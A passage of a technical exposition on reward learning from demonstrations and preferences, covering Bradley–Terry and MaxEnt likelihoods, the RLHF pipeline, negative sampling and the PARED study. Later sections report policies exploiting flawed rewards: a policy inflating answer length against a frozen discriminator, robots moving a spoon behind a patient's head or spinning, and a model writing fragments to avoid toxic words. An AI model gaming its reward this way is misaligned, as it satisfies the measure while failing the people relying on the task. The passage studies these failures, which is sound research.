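Substituting p(i) = exp r(i) / Z cancels the partition function and leaves

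exp r(w) / (exp r(w) + exp r(l)) = σ(r(w) − r(l)).

This is Bradley–Terry. A later section considers choices that break the assumption.

For language models the full distribution has an extra factor. Training usually starts from an existing model, which gives answer i the probability p₀(i), and penalises the new policy for moving away from it. The resulting policy is

p(i) ∝ p₀(i) exp(r(i)/τ).

Here τ is a *temperature*, the inverse of the rationality coefficient β. The same step from the full set to a pair now gives

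P(w beats l) = p₀(w) exp(r(w)/τ) / (p₀(w) exp(r(w)/τ) + p₀(l) exp(r(l)/τ)).

Li and colleagues point out that this formula reduces to Bradley–Terry if p₀ is uniform. Real language models are far from uniform. If the starting model writes a polite answer nine times as often as a curt one and both have the same reward, the formula predicts that the polite answer wins 90 per cent of comparisons, while Bradley–Terry predicts 50 per cent.

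Li and colleagues' algorithm keeps p₀ in the demonstration term and uses plain Bradley–Terry for the preferences, so the two terms do not strictly come from one choice model. One argument for this is that a labeller who sees two answers side by side has no reason to care how often a language model would have written each one.

### Fitting jointly, by Bayes' rule or in sequence

A joint fit maximises L(θ) using both data sets throughout. The main alternatives use the demonstrations first and the preferences second, and differ in how much information the first stage passes to the second.

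The Bayesian route carries all of it. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution over θ before any data, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the demonstrations to get a *posterior*. This posterior then serves as the prior for the preferences:

P(θ given all data) ∝ P(θ) × P(demonstrations given θ) × P(preferences given θ).

The order in which the likelihoods are multiplied makes no difference. With a flat prior, the peak of the final posterior is the joint fit with λ = n_P/n_D. The posterior also retains the uncertainty around the peak, which a robot can use to choose its next question. Palan and colleagues generate pairs of trajectories for which either answer would rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible. They ask for demonstrations first because they regard a demonstration as more informative and a preference as more accurate. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues let a robot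 choose whichever type of feedback it expected to be most informative, and asking for demonstrations early and comparisons later worked best. Data collected in this order can still go into a joint fit.

The method of Palan and colleagues follows the exact rule except that it omits the partition function Z. Its posterior after the demonstrations is proportional to exp(β Σ θ·φ_d). Z depends on θ, so omitting it changes the answer unless Z is about the same for every θ the prior allows. Suppose the only feature is length, the available routes are 5, 6 and 10 miles long, and the person takes the shortest. At θ = 0 and β = 1, the MaxEnt gradient is 5 − 7 = −2, so a gradient step makes the weight on length negative and favors shorter routes. Without Z the gradient is +5, so the step favors longer routes.

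Brown and colleagues describe fitting in sequence as the standard approach. In its simplest form, engineers train a reward model on demonstrations and then continue training it on preferences alone. The second stage starts from the fitted θ, with no record of how much data supported it. If the reward is linear, each preference step moves θ along some φ_w − φ_l, so the second stage can change only the combinations of features in which the compared options differ. In the toy example, comparisons between A and C would change the weight on politeness and leave the weight on brevity as the demonstrations set it. But if the second stage runs until the preference likelihood reaches its maximum, the weight on politeness comes entirely from the preferences, even if there were 10,000 demonstrations and only 20 pairs.

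In a neural network, the same parameters affect many features, so the preference stage can disturb parts of the reward that the preferences do not cover. Brown and colleagues warn that information found only in the demonstrations may be forgotten, or may never enter the reward if the policy explores too little during the first stage.

### What the language-model pipeline computes

The usual pipeline for language models is also sequential, but it uses the demonstrations differently. Engineers first train the model to imitate the demonstrations, which is called *supervised fine-tuning*. They then fit a reward to the preferences alone. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise that reward, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The penalty is τ times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, Σ p(i) log(p(i)/p_D(i)), where p is the model being trained and p_D is the fine-tuned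 model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart.

Li and colleagues work out what this pipeline produces for a single question with a short list of answers, each with its own free reward. Supervised fine-tuning makes p_D(i) equal to the share of demonstrations that are answer i. One can write this as a softmax, p_D(i) ∝ exp(R_D(i)/τ), so the demonstrations have in effect taught a reward R_D even though nobody fitted one. The preferences teach a second reward, R_P. The last stage maximises

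Σ p(i) R_P(i) − τ Σ p(i) log(p(i)/p_D(i)).

With a multiplier μ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to one, setting the derivative with respect to p(i) to zero gives R_P(i) − τ log(p(i)/p_D(i)) − τ + μ = 0. Therefore

p(i) ∝ p_D(i) exp(R_P(i)/τ) ∝ exp((R_D(i) + R_P(i))/τ).

The final policy is a softmax of the sum of two separately learned rewards.

The joint fit behaves differently. With two options, only the reward gap x = r(1) − r(2) matters, and the model picks option 1 with probability p = σ(x). Let p_D be the share of demonstrations that are option 1, and p_P the share of comparisons that it wins. The derivative of L with respect to x is (p_D − p) + λ(p_P − p), which is zero when

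p = (p_D + λ p_P) / (1 + λ).

The joint fit is a weighted average of the two policies that the data sets would give separately.

If both sources favour the first option 80 to 20, averaging them gives 80 to 20 for every λ. In the pipeline, with τ = 1, each source contributes a reward gap of log 4, or about 1.39. The gaps add up to log 16, so the odds become 16 to 1, or about 94 to 6. The table compares the two methods as the preferences change.

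| Demonstrations favour option 1 | Preferences favour option 1 | Joint fit, λ = 1 | Sum of rewards, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 80% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

When the rewards are added, the preferences serve to adjust the demonstrated behaviour, so an even split among them changes nothing. In the joint fit, both data sets measure the same quantity, so an even split is evidence that the two options are about equally good.

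The sum also doesn't account for how much data each source has. In an example from Li and colleagues, two options are equally good. The 100 demonstrations are split evenly between them, but option 1 happens to win six of the ten comparisons. The joint fit with λ = n_P/n_D gives option 1 a probability of 56/110, or 51 per cent, while the pipeline gives 60 per cent. Swapping the two data sets, so that the demonstrations are few and noisy, gives the same two numbers. With two options, the variance of the joint estimate is p(1 − p)/(n_D + n_P), which is smaller than the variance from either source alone.

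More data would remove the noise but would not stop the pipeline from doubling the gap between the options. If people choose option 1 in 80 per cent of cases, the pipeline's estimate converges on 94 per cent. The effect does not appear when people choose both options equally often, because the gap is then zero.

The doubling is a fault in a model of how people choose, where 94 to 6 is wrong. It may improve a chatbot's policy, because a user who asks a question wants the better answer every time. Engineers can make the policy from a joint fit equally decisive by sharpening the softmax after fitting the reward. They then choose the amount of sharpening themselves, whereas in the pipeline it depends partly on how often the demonstrators agreed.

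The pipeline can also exclude answers altogether. If no demonstration contains answer i, then p_D(i) = 0, and the product p_D(i) exp(R_P(i)/τ) is zero however strongly people prefer that answer. Li and colleagues simulate 50 options, where the demonstrations leave out the last few and the preferences cover all of them. The pipeline gives the missing options no probability, while the joint fit avoids the problem. A real language model gives every answer at least a tiny probability, so an answer missing from the demonstrations can still become likely, but only if its reward is much higher than the others'.

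### More than two options

For a longer list, the joint fit with λ = n_P/n_D satisfies one equation per option:

n_i + w_i = p(i) × (n_D + Σ m_ij / (p(i) + p(j))), summing over the other options j.

Here n_i is the number of demonstrations of option i, w_i is the number of comparisons it won, and m_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. Li and colleagues rewrite the solution as a weighted average of the two separate policies. This is exact for two options but not for three or more, because p(i) + p(j) then differs between the joint policy and the preference-only policy.

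The joint estimate can even lie outside the range of the two separate estimates. Suppose 1,000 demonstrations contain 100 of A, 800 of B and 100 of C. People also compared A with B 100,000 times, preferring each half the time, and A with C ten times, preferring C nine times.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Preferences only | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| Joint fit, λ = n_P/n_D | 44% | 45% | 11% |
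| Sum of rewards, τ = 1 | 6% | 44% | 50% |

The joint fit gives A 44 per cent, although neither source alone gives it more than 10. The preferences show precisely that the split between A and B is even, and the demonstrations show much more precisely than the preferences how often people choose C. The joint fit relies on each source where it has the most data. The sum of rewards puts C first because of ten comparisons.

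### Temperature and early stopping

The figure of 94 to 6 assumes that the preference model and the KL penalty use the same temperature, which then cancels. Engineers usually fit the reward with a temperature of 1 and choose the penalty's temperature, τ, separately. The odds in the example are then 4 × 4^(1/τ), which is 8 to 1 (about 89 to 11) at τ = 2 and 64 to 1 at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.1 they exceed four million to 1, so the preferences overwhelm the demonstrations.

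The joint fit has a similar difficulty if people compare more carefully than they demonstrate. The same reward gap might then produce an 80 to 20 split in the demonstrations and a 94 to 6 split in the comparisons. If the modeller assumes one β for both, every λ gives a compromise between the two splits.

Training rarely reaches the exact maximum, so the result also depends on where it stops. The reinforcement learning stage moves from the fine-tuned model's 80 to 20 towards 94 to 6, so stopping it early gives a split in between. Stopping the reward fit when its gap is only half of log 4 gives 89 to 11, even if the reinforcement learning stage then runs to the end. A joint fit that starts from a reward of zero gives a more even split than 80 to 20 if it stops early.

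In a joint fit, early stopping can also change the balance between the sources. Brown and colleagues observe that a reward model quickly learns to separate demonstrations from the agent's own behaviour, because the two look very different. Preferences are harder to fit because they compare pieces of the agent's behaviour with each other. A short run therefore favours the demonstrations, much as a smaller λ would. Brown and colleagues stop training when the loss has changed by less than 10 per cent on three consecutive steps.

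A rule of this kind needs a loss that converges. The exact MaxEnt loss cannot fall below zero, because it is the negative logarithm of a probability. But many implementations replace it with the average reward of sampled behaviour minus the average reward of the demonstrations, and scaling up the reward can lower that difference without limit. For this reason, Brown and colleagues had to fix the number of training passes in advance for their MaxEnt baseline, and tried one, two, four and eight. Their own method uses a softmax that compares each demonstration with the agent's trajectories and includes the demonstration itself in the denominator, which keeps the loss above zero. They also prove that once the sum of all these losses, including those for preferences, is below log 2, the reward ranks every winner above its loser.

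## What do the negatives teach the reward?

The MaxEnt gradient depends on the model's expected features, which engineers usually have to estimate from a small sample of candidates. A poor sample can reverse the order in which the reward ranks candidates.

Below, μ(i) is the probability that a demonstration is candidate i, and ν(i) is the probability that the sampler draws candidate i as a negative.

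### Estimating the expected features from samples

A plain average over the draws estimates the expected features under ν, but the gradient needs them under the model. *Importance sampling* corrects for the difference by giving each drawn candidate the weight

w(j) = exp r(j) / ν(j).

Dividing by ν(j) corrects for the sampler drawing some candidates more often than others. The average weight estimates Z, and the weighted average Σ w(j) φ_j / Σ w(j) estimates the expected features.

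Suppose θ = (2,1) and the sampler draws A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Ten typical draws contain two As, two Bs and six Cs. Each A has weight 36.9, each B 13.6 and each C 1.7, so A, B and C receive 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the total weight, as in the full softmax. Without the division by ν(j), C would receive 23 per cent.

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used such weights to learn a reward without a model of the environment. A trajectory's probability is the product of one factor for the policy's choices and one for the environment's responses. The environment's factor is the same under the model and the sampler, so it cancels in the weight. Their model still has the risk-seeking bias described earlier. They also let the expected features differ from the demonstrated average by up to a small tolerance ε. In the dual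 problem, this becomes a penalty of ε|θ| on each reward weight θ, which keeps the reward weights finite even when the demonstrations are unanimous.

On a 50 × 50 grid where moves sometimes fail, the method learned a reward similar to the expert's from ten expert demonstrations and ten randomly sampled trajectories. Ordinary MaxEnt, which first had to estimate the grid's transition probabilities from samples, missed the large reward at the goal, and its policy earned nothing on average.

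Random sampling works much less well for a robot arm, because almost every random movement is useless and has a tiny exp r(j). The few draws with a larger exp r(j) then dominate the estimate. The best sampler draws each candidate in proportion to exp r(j), which makes all the weights equal. But that distribution is the model itself, and it changes whenever θ does. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) therefore updates the reward with the samples collected so far, trains the policy a little on the new reward, draws the next samples from that policy, and repeats.

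Small samples can also leave the estimated likelihood with no upper limit. The estimated log-likelihood of a demonstration d is r(d) minus the logarithm of the average weight, which estimates Z. If d is not among the samples, the fit can raise r(d) without raising the estimate of Z. Finn and colleagues report that this happens often in practice, so they add the demonstrations to the samples. This requires an estimate of how likely each demonstration was, which they get by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the demonstrated trajectories.

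*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) weights this mixed sample using a denominator of half the estimated demonstration density plus half the policy's density. Without the demonstration density, a candidate that people often demonstrate but the policy almost never produces would receive an enormous weight. The paper also points out that at the true reward, the ideal sampling distribution is that of the demonstrations, so the ideal negatives are as good as the demonstrations.

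Finn and colleagues tested the weights on a simulated point mass with a known trajectory distribution. Dropping them gave roughly the right average path but far too much variation around it. They then compared their method with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a real robot, using 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. Their policy placed a dish in a rack every time, while the older method never did. Their success rate at pouring almonds into a cup was 84.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the older method.

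The learned reward was less successful than the policy. When they trained a new policy from scratch on the finished reward, pouring succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. They attribute this to the choice of samples, which had trained the reward to separate good movements from bad only near those the policy had tried.

### Finding the demonstration among the samples

*Noise-contrastive estimation* avoids estimating Z. Its ranking version mixes one demonstration with K negatives drawn from ν and fits the reward to predict which of the K + 1 candidates is the demonstration.

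Bayes' rule gives the correct prediction. If candidate k is the demonstration, the set has probability μ(k) times the product of ν(j) over all the others. Dividing by the product of ν over the whole set leaves μ(k)/ν(k), so

P(k is the demonstration) = (μ(k)/ν(k)) / Σ (μ(j)/ν(j)), summing over the K + 1 candidates.

If people choose by the softmax, μ(k) = exp r(k)/Z. The Z cancels, and the right-hand side becomes a softmax of the corrected scores r(k) − log ν(k). Fitting this softmax recovers the same reward as the full MaxEnt likelihood. With a single negative l it becomes

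P(d is the demonstration) = σ([r(d) − log ν(d)] − [r(l) − log ν(l)]),

which is Bradley–Terry with a correction for the sampling distribution.

Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, prove that the ranking version converges on the true choice probabilities for any K, including K = 1. As K grows, the variance falls towards that of the full likelihood. Importance sampling has no such guarantee at a fixed sample size. With one sample, the weighted average of the features is that sample's features, whatever its weight, so the gradient is φ_d − φ_l. This doesn't depend on θ, so nothing stops θ from growing. Li and colleagues' language-model update, described earlier, has this form, and it can converge only because they keep retraining the policy that supplies the sample.

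Another version of noise-contrastive estimation classifies each candidate separately as a demonstration or a negative. Ma and Collins show that this version requires either Z to be the same for every question or a separate constant for each question. This requirement is hard to meet for language, where the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. In the ranking version, all the candidates answer the same question, so the constant cancels.

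### What happens without the correction

It is tempting to skip the correction and treat each demonstration as the winner of an ordinary preference pair against a sampled answer. To see what reward this produces, consider any two candidates i and j. The data contain i as the winner over j with probability μ(i)ν(j), and j as the winner over i with probability μ(j)ν(i). The Bradley–Terry fit matches the resulting win rate:

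σ(r(i) − r(j)) = μ(i)ν(j) / (μ(i)ν(j) + μ(j)ν(i)).

Solving for the reward gap gives r(i) − r(j) = log(μ(i)/ν(i)) − log(μ(j)/ν(j)). One reward satisfies this for every pair at once:

r(i) = log μ(i) − log ν(i) + a constant.

The fitted reward is the logarithm of a *density ratio*, so it is high for candidates that are more common among the demonstrations than among the negatives, regardless of how common they are overall. In the following example, it ranks the candidates in the opposite order to the demonstrators.

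| Candidate | Demonstrations, μ | Negatives, ν | μ/ν | log μ − log ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | −0.34 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.69 |

People demonstrate A most often, but the sampler produces A even more often, so A receives the lowest reward. With the toy features, the fitted weights are θ = (−1.03, −0.29), which penalise both politeness and brevity. Restoring the correction gives θ = (0.92, 0.41) from the same data.

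Whether the reversed reward does harm depends on how it is used. If engineers start from the policy ν and train it on this reward with a KL penalty of strength τ, the trained policy is proportional to ν(i) exp(r(i)/τ). At τ = 1 the two factors of ν cancel and the trained policy is exactly μ, so the reward does no harm. At τ = 0.1 the trained policy chooses C 90 per cent of the time, though the demonstrators chose it only 20 per cent of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers from ν yields C whenever the 16 include one, which happens 81 per cent of the time.

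Human-labelled preference pairs don't need the correction. If a person sees i and j and says which is better, the chance of that pair appearing is the same whichever one wins, so it cancels. In the uncorrected pairs, the "label" records only where each answer came from. A joint objective that adds the two kinds of pair therefore has two incompatible targets, even when people are perfectly consistent. In the example, someone whose preferences follow log μ prefers A to C 71 per cent of the time, but the uncorrected pairs imply 26 per cent.

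### Refitting against the current policy

Many methods redraw the negatives from the current policy π as it improves. The target of the uncorrected fit then becomes log μ − log π, which changes with every policy update. Suppose π starts at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and moves halfway to the demonstration distribution μ, reaching (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). The reward gap between C and A falls from 1.03 to 0.47. When π reaches μ, all the gaps are zero. If π overshoots to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), A becomes the highest-scoring candidate and the reward pushes the policy back toward μ.

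Refitting thus keeps the policy from going past the demonstrations, but the reward becomes less informative as training succeeds. Once the policy is perfectly trained, the reward is flat and cannot be used to train another policy or rank a new set of answers. The corrected likelihood has the target log μ whatever the negatives are, so the gradient goes to zero as the fit succeeds, but the reward keeps its shape.

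### Hard, easy and false negatives

In the gradient of the pairwise log-likelihood, a negative l paired with a demonstration d has weight σ(r(l) − r(d)). A *hard negative*, with the same reward as the demonstration, has weight 0.5. An *easy negative*, with a reward 5 lower, has weight 0.007, so it takes about 75 of them to move θ as far as one hard negative. In the MaxEnt gradient, each negative has weight p_j, which is also tiny for an easy negative. A page of gibberish therefore changes the reward model early in training, but has almost no effect once its reward is far below the demonstration's.

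In a large candidate set, nearly all random draws are easy negatives. If 1,000 of the 3.5 billion routes in the earlier road example are plausible, a million random draws have a one in four chance of including any of them. Finn and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulation, where more samples from the same fixed distribution generally did not improve the older methods. A partly trained policy produces harder negatives.

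*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for human preferences, treating all pairs as equally informative dilutes the signal from the most informative ones. The likelihood already gives the most surprising pairs more weight, and increasing that weight further would also give labelling mistakes more influence.

Hard negatives can also be *false negatives*, which are good candidates that nobody demonstrated. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, E and F, and the only demonstrator wrote E. If F is the sampled negative, the gradient is half of φ_E − φ_F, which lowers F's reward even though F is as good as E. With many demonstrators, some would write F and the opposing gradients would cancel. The corrected ranking likelihood therefore still converges on the right reward, but false negatives slow it down.

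Language-model data rarely contain many demonstrations for the same question, so the cancelling has to happen across questions. It works if the differences between demonstrations and false negatives are random. It fails if they are systematic, as when one careful writer produces all the demonstrations and a small model produces all the negatives. The reward then learns the writer's style along with the writer's standards, and the likelihood cannot tell them apart. (The demonstrator may also have been unable to choose the negative at all, which is a problem for the next section.)

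### Failed demonstrations

People can also supply negatives deliberately. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016), observe that someone learning a task by trial and error produces many failures, and that some tasks are easier to fail on purpose than to succeed at. They extend maximum causal entropy to use both successful and failed demonstrations while keeping the optimisation convex. On simulated and real robot data, their method learned faster and generalised better than the original, especially when there were few successful demonstrations.

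In *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Li and Zhang instead turn each failure into linear inequalities on the reward weights. Each inequality rules out half of the space of possible weights, and a Bayesian method then searches the remaining space.

The simplest way to use failures is to lower their likelihood while raising that of the successes, by maximising L⁺ − γL⁻, where L⁺ and L⁻ are the average MaxEnt log-likelihoods of the successes and the failures, and γ is a positive weight. In the thesis *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) argues against this additive form on the grounds that its two terms can trade off unpredictably and that γ has to be tuned. Islam favours a Bradley–Terry likelihood in which every success is preferred to every failure, and describes it as parameter-free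 once the trajectory weights are set.

The algebra supports the objection to the additive form. Let f⁺ and f⁻ be the average features of the successes and failures. If both come from the same candidate set, the two likelihoods contain the same log Z, and

L⁺ − γL⁻ = θ·(f⁺ − γf⁻) − (1 − γ) log Z.

For γ below 1, the objective is concave, and its gradient is zero when the expected features equal (f⁺ − γf⁻)/(1 − γ). This point lies past f⁺ in the direction away from f⁻, and it may be outside the range the candidates can produce. Suppose the successes are 60 per cent A, 30 per cent B and 10 per cent C, and the failures are 20 per cent A, 20 per cent B and 60 per cent C. C would then need probability (0.1 − 0.6γ)/(1 − γ), which is zero at γ = 1/6 and negative above it, so there is no finite solution when γ is one sixth or above. At γ = 1, the log Z terms cancel, leaving a linear objective with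 no upper bound.

The trouble comes from the gradient. Lowering the log-likelihood of a failure adds γ times (the expected features minus the failure's features). This term does not shrink as the failure becomes improbable, so the fit keeps lowering the reward of a failure that is already unlikely. In the pairwise likelihood, the weight on a pair becomes small once the success's reward is well above the failure's. On the same data, the pairwise fit gives A, B and C finite rewards of 1.10, 0.41 and −1.79, and it has no γ to choose.

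The case for using the pairwise form as a complete replacement is much weaker. By the density-ratio result, its reward is the log frequency among successes minus the log frequency among failures. If 50 per cent of successes and 70 per cent of failures involve treatment A, A gets a low reward. In a hospital, this could happen because doctors give A more often to the sickest patients. Islam matches patients by initial risk when estimating which decisions matter, but the likelihood still pairs every success with every failure, including low-risk successes with high-risk failures.

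The pairwise likelihood also doesn't depend on options in neither group, whereas MaxEnt lowers the reward of an option that people could have chosen but didn't. The pairwise likelihood isn't quite free of parameters, because the thesis limits every reward weight to between −1 and 1, which sets the scale of the reward.

It is better to keep both by adding λ times the pairwise term, with the failures as the losers, to the MaxEnt likelihood of the successes. This gives the joint objective of the previous section. This objective can never exceed zero, so no value of λ produces the runaway behaviour of the additive form. We still have to choose λ, but a bad choice only shifts the compromise between the two terms.

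Islam's experiments leave the question open. They use three sets of hospital records, where the task is to predict treatments that prevent septic shock, and one set from a tutoring system. Dropping the failures lowered the Jaccard index, a measure of overlap between predicted and actual actions, from 0.794 to 0.540 on the Mayo Clinic data and from 0.633 to 0.623 on the tutoring data. But on the Mayo data, removing either of two other components also lowered the index to about 0.55, so the drop may be due more to how the parts depend on each other than to the loss of the failures. The thesis does not test the additive form.

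### A reward from eight features

PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations) is the most detailed recent test of sampled negatives in language models. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) built it in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* to learn a reward from demonstrations alone, using few enough features that a person can inspect the result.

PARED describes each answer by eight numbers. Two are helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a language model, five measure how much the answer draws on each of five topics, and one is the answer's length. A logistic *discriminator* takes these numbers, their squares and their products, and estimates the probability D that an answer is a demonstration rather than a sample from the policy. The reward is log D.

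If the discriminator is unlimited in flexibility and trained on equal numbers of demonstration and policy samples, the best one is D = μ/(μ + π), where μ and π are now the distributions of the eight features. Its log-odds are log μ − log π, which is again the log of the density ratio. The real discriminator is simpler. Wiliński and colleagues show that it has nothing left to learn exactly when the demonstrations and the policy have the same averages for the features, their squares and their products, which amounts to feature matching with a longer list of features.

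The main demonstrations are 4,000 answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to prompts from a public Anthropic data set. Half address adults and half children, and each audience has its own discriminator. In the first experiment the negatives came from another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B. On held-out prompts, the discriminator scored a random demonstration above a random negative 83.3 per cent of the time for adults and 91.0 per cent for children. (This figure is the AUC, usually written 0.833 and 0.910; chance is 0.5.)

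Some of that success came from recognising which model wrote an answer. In a control experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote both kinds of answer, with the demonstration instructions for one and neutral instructions for the other. The AUC fell to 0.676, from 0.875 for the two audiences pooled in the original comparison. The features evidently carry information about the writer as well as about how well an answer suits its audience.

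Separating demonstrations from negatives was also easier than choosing among negatives. Wiliński and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from GPT-OSS-20B and compared the highest-scoring answer with a random one from the other 15. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair in both orders, and they treated disagreements as ties and excluded them. The highest-scoring answer won 58.2 per cent of the remaining comparisons, with 62.7 per cent for children and 54.1 per cent for adults, though the adult result was statistically indistinguishable from chance. They suspect that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much. The density ratio suggests another reason, because a feature that separates GPT-5.1 from GPT-OSS-20B may not separate good GPT-OSS-20B answers from bad ones.

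PARED did better as a training signal. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3-4B, by reinforcement learning and refitted the discriminator against recent answers during training. They compared PARED with direct reward, which uses the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward, with no discriminator. They also compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. The winners in DPO's pairs were demonstrations, and the losers were saved answers from the Qwen policy. The table gives win rates against each original model, again without ties.

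| Method | Qwen, no fine-tuning first | Qwen, after supervised fine-tuning | Gemma, after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% | 61.8% |

On Qwen, PARED after supervised fine-tuning has the highest win rate, 85.8 per cent against 82.0 for DPO. The 95 per cent intervals overlap (83.0 to 88.2 and 78.9 to 84.7), and the two policies were not compared head to head. DPO also ran for 250 steps on fixed negatives, while PARED ran for 1,250 steps on fresh ones, so we can't tell from the gap how much the eight features contributed. On Gemma, the direct reward beat PARED by 14 points, which suggests that the discriminator was a worse training signal there than two of its inputs.

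With 500 demonstrations, PARED raised Qwen's win rate from 57.9 per cent after fine-tuning to 65.5 per cent. In a separate test with general-purpose prompts and demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2, the win rate was 56.1 per cent with fine-tuning alone, 66.6 per cent with fine-tuning followed by PARED, and 71.7 per cent with PARED alone.

The results after fine-tuning are puzzling given the fading signal. Fine-tuning had already brought Qwen so close to the demonstrations that the discriminator's AUC began at 0.522, barely above chance. Further training still raised the win rate by almost seven points, even though the distance between the policy's features and the demonstrations' had tripled by the last measurement, from 0.0075 to 0.0236. So the improvement did not come from a closer match on the eight features. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may reflect the judge's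 preferences in style or length, and they used only one judge.

Their length test shows most clearly what fresh negatives do. Starting from the fine-tuned Qwen, they fitted the discriminator once, then froze it. The reward had positive coefficients on length and length squared for both audiences, and the KL penalty was weak (τ = 0.01). During training, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the AUC had fallen to 0.076, so the frozen reward ranked the policy's long answers above the demonstrations about 92 per cent of the time.

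The frozen discriminator had no negatives from the later stages of training, so nothing lowered the score of an answer three times too long. When refitting supplied those negatives, with the same features and starting model, the average answer grew only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the AUC stayed near 0.54. The policy trained with the refitted discriminator won 85.8 per cent of its comparisons with the original model, against 58.1 per cent for the policy trained with the frozen one. In direct comparisons between the two policies, the first won 84.2 per cent of the time.

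Removing length from the features worked almost as well. Without it, the frozen and refitted rewards gave win rates of 83.7 and 84.6 per cent, so refitting mattered mainly because the reward contained a feature that the policy could easily exploit. An engineer who spots such a feature in advance can delete it, but a neural network reward has no short list of named features to inspect, so fresh negatives may be the only practical way to find it.

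## How does the comparison set change what is learned?

Both gradients are weighted sums of differences between the chosen item's features and those of the alternatives. If a feature has the same value in the chosen item and every alternative, its differences are all zero and its weight gets no gradient.

Suppose answers have two features, "helpful" and "long", and a person chooses an answer that is both, (1,1). The gradient at θ = 0 depends on the alternatives the chosen answer was compared with.

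| Rivals | Gradient at θ = 0 | What the fit rewards |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0), helpful but short | (0, 0.50) | Length only |
| (0,1), long but unhelpful | (0.50, 0) | Helpfulness only |
| Both of these | (0.33, 0.33) | Each equally |
| (0,0), short and unhelpful | (0.50, 0.50) | Each equally |

The last two gradients point the same way, but the two comparison sets can rule out different weights. When the chosen answer is compared with (0,0), the likelihood depends only on the sum of the two weights, so θ = (1,1), (2,0) and (5,−3) fit equally well. When it is compared with (1,0) and (0,1) together, the weights (5,−3) give it a probability of only 5 per cent.

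With a linear reward, the likelihood is flat along any direction v for which v·(φ_d − φ_j) is zero in every comparison. Determining all the weights θ therefore requires as many linearly independent differences as there are features. Along a flat direction, the result depends on the fitting method. Gradient steps that start from zero never move θ in that direction, and a penalty on the squared length of θ also keeps it at zero there. In the last row, both methods give helpfulness and length equal weight, even if the person doesn't care about length.

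### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

Testing the reward on held-out pairs doesn't expose this problem if those pairs have the same gaps as the training pairs. For example, a reward for length alone ranks every pair of (1,1) against (0,0) correctly.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced such failures on simulated robot tasks. They generated trajectories by taking a policy trained on the true reward and replacing a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. The largest data set contained all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 trajectories, labelled using the true reward. They fitted a neural network to the labels and trained a new policy on the fitted reward.

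| Task | Reward's accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one, so the fault was in the reward, not the reinforcement learning.

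In the feeding task, almost every trajectory brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. On that approach, the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position shrink together, and the network learned to reward a lower signed difference. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, high reward was slightly correlated with fast joint movement in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

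Removing inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, where the spoon's position is a legitimate input that the network used wrongly. The training data lacked comparisons with the spoon behind the head.

Fresh comparisons were not enough in a robot experiment by Tien and colleagues. They repeatedly drew ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled them against each other and against the old ones, and refitted the reward. After 50 rounds the test error was still very low, but the policy was still poor. Refitting worked better in PARED, perhaps because its discriminator was so simple, whereas Tien and colleagues added new pairs to an old data set and fine-tuned a neural network.

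### Measuring what the data leave open

A Bayesian fit can reveal flat directions, because the posterior stays as wide as the prior in directions where the comparisons provide no evidence. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. Each pair contains an answer from a model trained to avoid toxic language and one from the original model. The paper fits a linear Bradley–Terry reward to the models' internal features and summarises the remaining uncertainty by the log determinant of the posterior covariance, which falls as the posterior shrinks.

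For Llama-3.2-1B, this measure was −196 after one round of fitting and −897 after five rounds, with each posterior used as the next prior. Accuracy on pairs hardly changed (76.0 and 75.2 per cent), but the reward from the first round was much worse for training. A policy trained on it avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did.

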